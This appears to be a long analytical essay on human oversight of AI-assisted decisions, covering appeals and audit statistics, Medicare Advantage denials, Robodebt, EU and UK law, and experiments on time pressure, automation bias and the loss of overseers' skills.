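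Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, in *Beyond explainability*, distinguish an explanation, which helps someone understand how a system reached a result, from a justification, which gives reasons the result is good under some standard. Suppose a system refuses a claim because it counted a wage twice. A letter describing that calculation would explain the refusal but couldn't justify it, because the rule counts each wage once. To challenge the refusal, the claimant needs the evidence behind the income figure, the standard the decision should meet, and somebody with the power to compare the two.

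More technical detail might not help her. One developer interviewed for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* doubted whether people could critically evaluate or contest the system's output.

Some computer scientists want to build the means of contesting an output into the AI itself. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) notes that most work treats contesting as something that happens after the system produces its output, and proposes systems that can exchange arguments with people. In such a system, the claimant could attack the premise "she has two wages" and see whether the conclusion still held. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) addresses the related mathematical problem of how to adjust the weights between arguments until a chosen conclusion reaches a desired strength. This would show a reviewer which weights the refusal depends on, but not which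 weights are right, since the same method would also find weights that produce a wrong decision.

### What a reversal rate hides

Suppose the department makes 10,000 decisions and 1,000 are wrong. Claimants contest 200 decisions, and reviewers rightly reverse 120 of them. Two rates describe the result:

reversal rate = 120 ÷ 200 = 60%

correction rate = 120 ÷ 1,000 = 12%

The department gets 90% of its decisions right, but its appeals system leaves 880 of the 1,000 errors in place. Someone who saw only the reversal rate could mistakenly conclude that the appeals system works well, or that the department gets most of its decisions wrong.

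The department can count its appeals and reversals, but it doesn't know that 1,000 decisions are wrong. With the same 120 reversals, the correction rate would be 80% if there were 150 wrong decisions and 4% if there were 3,000. People who appeal tend to have stronger cases, or more time, confidence or help from a lawyer, so they are not a random sample. Appeals rarely reveal errors in the claimant's favour, because few people contest a payment that is too high.

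The department can estimate how many decisions were wrong with a random audit. It picks 400 of the 10,000 decisions at random, and reviewers decide them again from the original documents without seeing the AI's draft. If they find 40 errors, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about three percentage points. That range implies between about 700 and 1,300 wrong decisions, and a correction rate between 9% and 17%. The department should also audit some of the 80 appeals it rejected, because a reviewer may have upheld a wrong decision.

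The audit would also detect a change that looks like progress but makes things worse. Suppose the department makes the appeal form longer, and the number of appeals falls from 200 to 50. Only people with very strong cases persist, and 45 of them win. The reversal rate has risen to 90%, but the correction rate has dropped to 4.5%.

Searching for similar cases can correct more mistakes than encouraging appeals. If some of the 120 reversals involve duplicate payslips, and a search of the files finds another 300 decisions with the same mistake, correcting those too raises the correction rate from 12% to 42%.

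### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

The same pattern appears at national scale in Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each person on Medicare they cover. Most people on Medicare are over 65. Insurers must approve some care before they will pay for it, a step called prior authorisation. A denial saves the insurer money, which is a reason to check how often denials are wrong.

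The figures below come from two analyses by the health policy organisation KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), and from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). The last column is the product of the two before it.

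| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All insurers, 2024 (KFF) | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, 19 insurers, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Standard requests, six large insurers, 2025 (KFF) | 12% | not published | 67% | unknown |

In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, and patients and their doctors did not appeal about 3.6 million of those denials. The share of appealed denials that were overturned fell from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025. This doesn't show that insurers' decisions improved, because the 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and only non-urgent requests. Insurers also had to publish only percentages, not the number of appeals.

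Appeal success rates vary with the type of care. In *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, Henry writes that the inspector general's companion report found insurers overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. About a third of patients denied such care appealed.

A denial overturned on appeal may have been correct on the evidence then available, because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a required document. The design of the appeals process may also affect the outcome. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to review their own denials more carefully. In Medicaid managed care, which has no such automatic step, insurers overturned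 47% of appealed denials in 2025.

The share of appealed denials that are overturned can greatly overstate how many of all denials are wrong. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2014–2016, insurers had overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed.

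The audit also allows a rough estimate of how many wrong denials are corrected on appeal. In 2018 insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorisation requests and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of the denials were wrong, or about 195,000, appeals corrected at most 44% of them. The true share could be much lower, because this estimate combines figures from different years and groups of insurers, and some reversals may have depended on new documents.

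These figures do not show how many denials involved AI. The best evidence on that comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, based on internal company documents. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was introducing several kinds of automation. In a test of one model, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes of a company committee, the increase was due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The documents don't indicate that the model itself issued denials, and UnitedHealthcare has said publicly that only people can make final denials.

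Another tool, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need care. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. In one case from 2019, it projected 16.6 days in a nursing facility, and naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17, according to the patient's lawyer. The timing is suggestive, but this is a single case. The inspector general found that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's nursing facility denials on appeal, but the summary of those findings does not mention an algorithm, so the 97% can't be taken as nH Predict's error rate.

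The Subcommittee also found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to correct bad denials early, or to deny care to the people least likely to appeal. In the second case, its reversal rate would fall while more of its errors went uncorrected.

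A class action over nH Predict may uncover more evidence. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer's use of the tool contradicted plan documents that promised decisions by clinicians (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). In March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over a broad set of documents (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). The case was still open in August, when the company filed its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026), so no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

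### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a computer but no machine learning. It compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, the Department of Human Services asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

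Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income. The department then tells her that it overpaid her.

People made the important choices. Officials decided to treat an average as proof of a debt, even though lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy had warned in 2014 that this might be unlawful. Automation let the government apply this method to hundreds of thousands of people without the checks that officers had previously made with employers. In approving a settlement in 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

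Nearly every step of objecting was difficult for recipients. Early letters did not explain the averaging or include the phone number of the team that dealt with it. The burden of proof had moved from the department to the recipient, who typically had 21 days to respond and might need payslips several years old from an employer that had since closed.

People who reached an independent reviewer could win. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where the rulings would have been public, but it accepted the loss in each case and kept sending letters to everyone else. In 2019, when Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the department recalculated it as zero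 before the court could rule on the method.

The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato brought a second case, in which the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was not valid. Refunds followed, and a royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Robodebt failed most seriously at the sixth step. For more than two years, successful challenges showed the department that its method was wrong, but it corrected only the files of the people who had complained.

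### The law in October 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, people can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Under the third, which a welfare department would normally rely on, the authorising law must provide its own suitable safeguards.

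The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a department could avoid the rule by adding an officer who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in the 2023 SCHUFA case, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, separately from the AI Act changes described below.

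The UK has moved further from the original rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules should still apply when an officer approves an output by reflex. In practice, that will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "meaningful".

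Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people like the officer can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits. Article 86 gives the claimant a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It gives her no right to a fresh review or a reversal, so she would have to look for those in the GDPR or national law.

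The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the application dates in July 2026. Under the amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 14 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Luxembourgish business federation FEDIL includes automatic logging among the postponed duties, so claimants may also have to wait for some of the records they would need.

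Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 stayed in place. The right to an explanation therefore appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a department could argue that it owes no explanation before then. It may also lack the information to give one. It would rely on the provider's instructions under Article 13, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* describes, but Article 13 is also postponed. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, claimants would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

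### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems and lets vendors and agencies shift blame to the person who signed off.

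The experiments on attention and reliance described earlier largely support his first point. The second is harder to test because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected without an oversight rule. But Article 22 clearly creates an incentive, since adding a person can remove the safeguards that apply to fully automated decisions.

Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show, with evidence, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

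One reply is that oversight fails because institutions organise it badly. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that human overseers are unreliable and borrows remedies from democratic government, which has long assumed that officials will err. These remedies include limited mandates, collective decisions and duties to give reasons. Another reply is that removing people can be worse. Robodebt removed officers who used to check with employers, and those checks would have stopped many false debts. Defenders of Article 14 can add that it requires a system people can oversee in practice, not just a human sign-off.

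These replies are good reasons to keep people involved, but Green's main demand still holds. Officers told to apply the averaging rule by hand would have raised the same unlawful debts, but more slowly. An agency that claims its staff can catch the system's errors should have to show this before launch, for example by planting errors for them to find. If the staff miss most of them, the agency should not count their approval as a safeguard.

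### Records and dissent inside the institution

Appeals and audits both depend on the department being able to reconstruct what happened. For each decision, it should keep the AI's draft, the version of the system, the documents the system read and any changes the officer made, with her reasons. It also needs provenance, a link from each figure to its source. A record showing that both halves of the €2,400 came from the same payslip would settle the claimant's case quickly.

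The department has to make this record at the time. If someone asks a language model six months later why it refused the claim, it may produce a plausible account that has little to do with the original output. The department also needs to keep the old version, because it may need to run past files again after it fixes a fault. One developer interviewed for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* said that teams often can't rerun an analysis with different assumptions after making their initial choices.

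Staff may know about a fault long before any claimant proves it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised detailed concerns about Robodebt with the head of her department in 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years. In 2018 the department responsible for social security policy received draft advice from an outside law firm that averaging was unlawful as the sole basis for a debt, but never had the advice finalised. Nobody who received these warnings had to act on them or explain in writing why not.

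A useful channel for dissent therefore goes to someone outside the team that owns the system. That person must reply with reasons by a deadline and can order a search for similar files. Whoever uses the channel also needs protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but an officer who merely thinks the system misreads payslips may not be reporting a breach. The department would have to protect her through its own rules, and it should keep override counts out of her performance review, so that she doesn't accept the system's draft just to avoid trouble.

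The department can check the channel by comparing objections with the results of its random audits. If objections fall but errors don't, officers may have stopped noticing the errors or given up on reporting them. A short anonymous survey could help show which. The department should also count how many objections led it to correct files other than the one in dispute, a number that was close to zero for most of the Robodebt scheme.

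## Decisions under time pressure, heavy workload and high stakes

An officer's authority to reject a draft helps the claimant only if the officer has time to find its errors. At ten to five, with thirty files left, she may sign a refusal that counts the claimant's wage twice, even though she knows the system's weaknesses and could have changed the letter. The word "pressure" covers several things, including deadlines, heavy workloads, stress and demands for output. These affect her checking in different ways and do not always make her rely more on the AI.

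### Four kinds of pressure

When a deadline limits the time a reviewer has for a decision, she leaves out the last steps of her check, and whatever she saw first influences her more because she has less time to reconsider it. She also has little reason to refer the file to a specialist who could not answer before the deadline.

With a heavy workload, no single file has a deadline, but time spent on one leaves less for the others, so she has to choose which files to check. The AI's summary is the quickest way to learn what a file contains, so she will probably read it before she forms a view. The specialists are likely to be busy too, which makes each referral slower.

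Stress comes from danger or fear of the consequences. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) summarises research in which stress narrowed people's attention and reduced their working memory. An officer facing an angry claimant may therefore fix on one piece of evidence and fail to notice that she needs help. That evidence need not be the AI's output. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

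Demands for output come from managers. An officer with a quota may skip a check she has time for, start from the AI's draft because the procedure requires it, and avoid referrals because they count against her figures. The insurer's goal of staying within 1% of an algorithm's projection, described earlier, was such a demand. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly that if commanders write standing procedures that have soldiers trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders, not with automation bias in the soldiers.

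Time pressure, heavy workload and high stakes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, hiring more officers reduces each officer's workload but does not remove a quota that rewards quick approvals.

High stakes should make the officer refer more files, while a backlog gives her a reason to refer fewer. The confidence she needs before she decides a file herself is

1 − (cost of a referral ÷ cost of a wrong decision).

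In the earlier example, a wrong decision lost ten hours and a referral took one, so she needed a 90% chance of being right to decide without a referral. If the specialists' backlog doubles the time a referral takes, the threshold falls to 80%. If instead a wrong decision loses fifty hours, it rises to 98%. Making fewer referrals on a busy day can therefore be reasonable for ordinary claims, but much less so for the most serious ones.

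People may not adjust their reliance on AI well when the stakes are high. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. In one of them, high risk changed people's stated trust in the AI more than their reliance on it. Time limits can also change how much risk people accept, but the effect depends on how researchers impose them. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Consumer Researcher's summary of a meta-analysis of 83 papers, reports that studies comparing a time limit with no limit found more risk-taking under time pressure than studies comparing a tight limit with a looser one.

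### Deadlines and the order of advice

Swaroop and colleagues used logic puzzles to study time pressure. Online participants chose a medicine for a sick alien, using its symptoms and a list of rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation, with a short reason, alongside the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the recommendation. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, but they could keep working after the countdown ended.

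In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the clocks. The table shows how the clocks changed the results. A second-best answer counts as half right. Overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

| Help | Accuracy, without → with clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
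| AI's answer first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

The clocks significantly raised overreliance among people who saw the AI's answer first, but their accuracy barely fell, probably because the AI was right more often than not. At the speeds in the table, someone who saw the AI's answer first would score about 22 points in 20 minutes, and someone who answered first about 17. Officers who are asked for their own answer first will make fewer decisions under time pressure, so a department should ask for it where a wrong decision does more harm than a late one.

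Whether it is better to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer also depends on the person. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, people who tended to overrely on the AI scored 70% on hard puzzles under time pressure when they had to answer first, compared with 55% when they saw the AI's answer first. The others were about equally accurate either way, and faster when they saw the AI's answer first. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs a proper test.

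In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without clocks. Among those who saw the AI's answer first, overreliance was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant. This may be partly because people who had worked against the clocks kept working fast after the clocks were removed. Officers who learn to skim during a busy month may likewise keep skimming when work is quiet.

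Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people counting and spatial reasoning tasks. The researchers separately varied the time people had to give a first answer and the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of changing the time for the first answer depended on the task. When people had less time to reconsider, they were less likely to follow the AI.

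Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that time pressure may keep people close to whichever answer came first, which would explain both patterns. If the AI's answer came first, people have less chance to move away from its errors, and if their own came first, they are less likely to accept a correction. If so, a department can't predict how a deadline will affect decisions until it knows whether officers see the AI's answer before forming their own.

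### Clinicians working against the clock

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

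One kind of genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), someone who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate when the AI was also wrong. Time pressure did not change this count, which was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown.

The wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure worsened automation bias. But there were only 19 cases in each group, and they varied so widely that chance could easily explain the difference. The 7% may also overstate the AI's influence. Everyone had the AI's help the second time, so the study can't show how many people would have switched to a wrong estimate on a second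 look without it.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that, across all the images, the countdown increased the weight people gave to the AI from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their confidence stayed almost the same, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5. Some of this extra reliance was reasonable, because the countdown made people's own estimates less accurate. Their average error when working alone rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points, while their average error with AI help under the countdown was 12.2 points. A longer analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), found that participants relied on the AI less if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone.

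Mastrianni and colleagues simulated medical emergencies in which 35 clinicians went through 12 cases of traumatic injury and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds on each case, then had 30 seconds left to decide. In some cases a display summarised the findings. In others it also gave recommendations at the end of the report, a quarter of which were deliberately wrong.

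Compared with no AI support, the display with recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision by 80%. The summary alone made no significant difference. Accuracy was not significantly lower when the recommendation was wrong. However, in about a third of decisions, clinicians had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared, so this result is limited evidence that they resist bad advice. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation 71 times and then changed a right answer to a wrong one only twice.

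In 51 decisions, clinicians chose a wrong answer before seeing a correct recommendation, then kept their answer. Showing recommendations earlier might have prevented some of these errors, but wrong recommendations would probably have misled more clinicians too. Every case had a time limit, so the study does not show how time pressure affected the decisions.

### Military decisions

Armies use AI to choose targets faster and with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI-based system called Maven, performed comparably to a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Such a reduction leaves far fewer people who could notice a wrong target.

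In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Automation bias varied with people's background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

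In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and views and knowledge of AI.

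By the researchers' count, the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. But judging by the number of trials, the count may include every easier round with AI advice, so many of the "rejections" may come from people who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) as when told that it was still being tested (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result shows only that cadets took evidence of testing seriously, not that they could recognise good advice.

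The cadets' training may not explain the difference either. They took the survey three years later than the public and came from one country's army. They also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but not for the year or the country.

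Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In their simulation, people had to tell enemies from civilians under uncertainty, and a robot randomly disagreed with some of their judgments. When it did, they usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. The two studies used different tasks and advisers, so the gap between their results is weak evidence that soldiers and civilians differ.

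Neither experiment shows what people would do in combat. The participants were in no danger, and their mistakes harmed no one. In the aircraft task, they judged one image at a time and could not wait for more information or escalate the decision to a superior. They also could not make errors of omission, which means failing to act because the system gave no alert.

Some military deadlines are too short for any useful human check. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch, but most of the checking has to happen earlier, when engineers design and test the system.

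### How much one reviewer can check

In most offices and clinics, pressure comes from the amount of work waiting. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines in practice depend on how many specimens are waiting, not on a time limit for each one.

Suppose a reviewer receives 600 AI outputs in an eight-hour day. That gives her 48 seconds for each. If a sound check takes four minutes, she can check 120 of them, or 20%, and the other 480 go out unread. Suppose also that 12 of the 600 are wrong and that a sound check catches 80% of the errors it covers. If she picks the outputs at random, she will find

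12 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 1.9 errors.

She could instead use triage, which means sorting the outputs by risk and checking the riskiest first. If this puts 75% of the errors among the 120 she checks, she will find

12 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 7.2 errors.

Another option is to spend 48 seconds on every output. Checks this short would beat random checking if they caught more than 16% of the errors, but they would have to catch 60% to match triage.

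Triage works only as well as the rule that sorts the outputs. Suppose the rule relies on the AI's own confidence, and the AI is usually confident when it is wrong. If only 10% of the errors fall among the outputs the reviewer checks, she will find about one, fewer than with random checking. She should therefore reserve some checks for a random sample of the outputs that the rule marks as safe. If the rule is working, 20 such checks a day will find an error only about once in two weeks, so it may take weeks to notice that the rule has stopped working. Seeded errors would reveal this sooner.

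Checking all 600 outputs properly would take five reviewers eight hours each, or 40 hours in total, and would find 9.6 errors. With triage, the first reviewer spends about 1.1 hours per error found. The other four spend a total of 32 hours on the remaining outputs and find only 2.4 more errors, at about 13 hours per error. Their work may still be worthwhile, because a wrong refusal took up 20 hours of the claimant's time in the earlier example.

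### Measuring decision quality as time shrinks

Accuracy alone doesn't show how well people decide under pressure, because an officer can protect her accuracy by working slowly or referring every difficult file. A measure of decision quality needs four parts:

- *Accuracy* is the share of decisions that are right.
- *Cost of errors* is the harm the wrong ones do.
- *Timeliness* is the share of decisions made while they are still useful.
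- *Appropriate escalation* is the share of cases needing a specialist that reach one in time, together with how few other cases are referred.

For some decisions, no one can check at the time whether the choice is correct. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) points out that a military plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a spurious correlation. Reviewers should judge such decisions on what the decision-makers knew at the time.

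A department can measure how quality falls as time shrinks by giving officers comparable sets of files with known answers, varying the time allowed, and plotting each of the four measures against the minutes per file. Each time limit should be tested on different officers, because the people in the alien experiment kept working quickly after the clocks were removed.

The table gives invented results for 100 files. Ten of the AI's drafts are wrong and ten files need a specialist. Each wrong decision counts as ten lost hours, and each referral or late decision counts as one. Officers have one eight-hour day and make no unnecessary referrals.

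| Minutes per file | Wrong decisions | Needed referrals made | Late decisions | Average cost per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 9 of 10 | 40 | 41 minutes |
| 4 | 3 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 23 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 39 minutes |
| 1 | 11 | 2 of 10 | 0 | 67 minutes |
| No review | 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 60 minutes |

Four minutes is the best of the review times tested. Eight minutes gives slightly better decisions, but 40 claimants have to wait. At one minute, hurried officers reverse so many good drafts that the results are worse than with no review. Somewhere between one and two minutes, the overall results are the same with or without review. An officer with less time than that signs the decision without adding any protection. The department should plot simple and difficult files separately, because difficult ones probably need more time before review helps.

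### Failure signatures in everyday work

Uniform decision times are one warning sign. If an officer spends 50 seconds on an irregular household and the same on a simple renewal, she is probably working to a set pace instead of responding to what is in the file. Times that cluster just below a target suggest the same.

Late escalation is harder to see in monthly totals, because the number of referrals may not change. The department should record how much of the available time has passed when an officer refers a file. If referrals increasingly arrive in the last hour before a deadline, specialists have little time to review the draft before they must either approve it or miss the deadline.

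Approval rates that rise with the queue are another warning. If officers approve 88% of drafts when ten files are waiting and 97% when a hundred are, they are probably checking less, since a longer queue doesn't make the AI more accurate. A seasonal rush of simple renewals could also explain the rise, so the department should compare files of the same type. If the difference remains, managers need to extend deadlines, add reviewers or reduce the number of files, because telling officers to be more careful won't give them more time.

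## Keeping the understanding needed to judge without AI

More time to check a draft helps an officer only if she still knows how to assess a claim herself. Before the drafting system arrived, she read the payslips, listed each source of income, added them up and found the rule that applied. Doing this every day kept her good at it. Now the AI does all four steps and she reads the result, so she no longer gets the practice that taught her to spot mistakes.

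The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then expect people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because something has usually gone wrong, but the operators get less practice than before. Bainbridge also noticed that the first supervisors of an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors would lack this experience. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

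Lin and colleagues apply the argument to AI that reasons and writes. When a system delivers a finished answer, people skip the steps where they would have stated an assumption or tried an odd case. Fluent wording also leads people to stop checking once an answer sounds right, rather than once they have tested it. These unexamined assumptions build up as "cognitive debt", which stays hidden as long as most outputs are correct. Lin and colleagues argue that a more accurate AI does not solve this, because fewer failures give people fewer chances to learn.

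### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin and colleagues divide the minimum understanding that an overseer needs into three capacities:

- *Verification* is the ability to find what is wrong with an output, such as an unsupported step or a contradiction hidden by smooth wording. The officer uses it when she sees that the income in the summary doesn't match the payslips.
- *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure and without an AI summary. She needs it to work out what the claimant should receive after she has rejected the AI's figure.
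- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise that a case should not go ahead, because evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to pass it to someone else.

They claim that strength in one capacity cannot make up for failure in another. If so, a department can't rely on an average test score. Suppose it sets a pass mark of 60%, and an officer scores 90% for verification, 90% for reconstruction and 30% for boundary awareness. She passes with an average of 70%, but she will confidently finish files she should have referred.

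The claim is too strong in other cases. An officer who can't rebuild a calculation, but reliably knows when a case is beyond her ability, can send the file to a specialist. Her boundary awareness makes up for her weak reconstruction if the specialist has the skill and the time. Lin and colleagues give no data on how the capacities combine. Researchers could test the claim by scoring people on each capacity and then seeing who recovers from real faults. If the claim is right, a person's lowest score should predict recovery better than her average.

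Lin and colleagues fill in their three-part template, described at the start, for healthcare as well as programming. They don't match the entries to the three capacities, but the entries correspond to them roughly as follows.

| Capacity | What a clinician must still understand | Test without AI | Sign of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Which findings contradict each other | Review a patient's chart that contains planted errors | She accepts an unsafe recommendation when an alert appears |
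| Reconstruction | Which conditions could explain the symptoms, and how | Work through a case without the AI's summary and list the possible diagnoses | She cannot contest a flawed recommendation in the time available |
| Boundary awareness | When the evidence is too thin to proceed | Decide whether to escalate a case with missing evidence | She escalates late or not at all |

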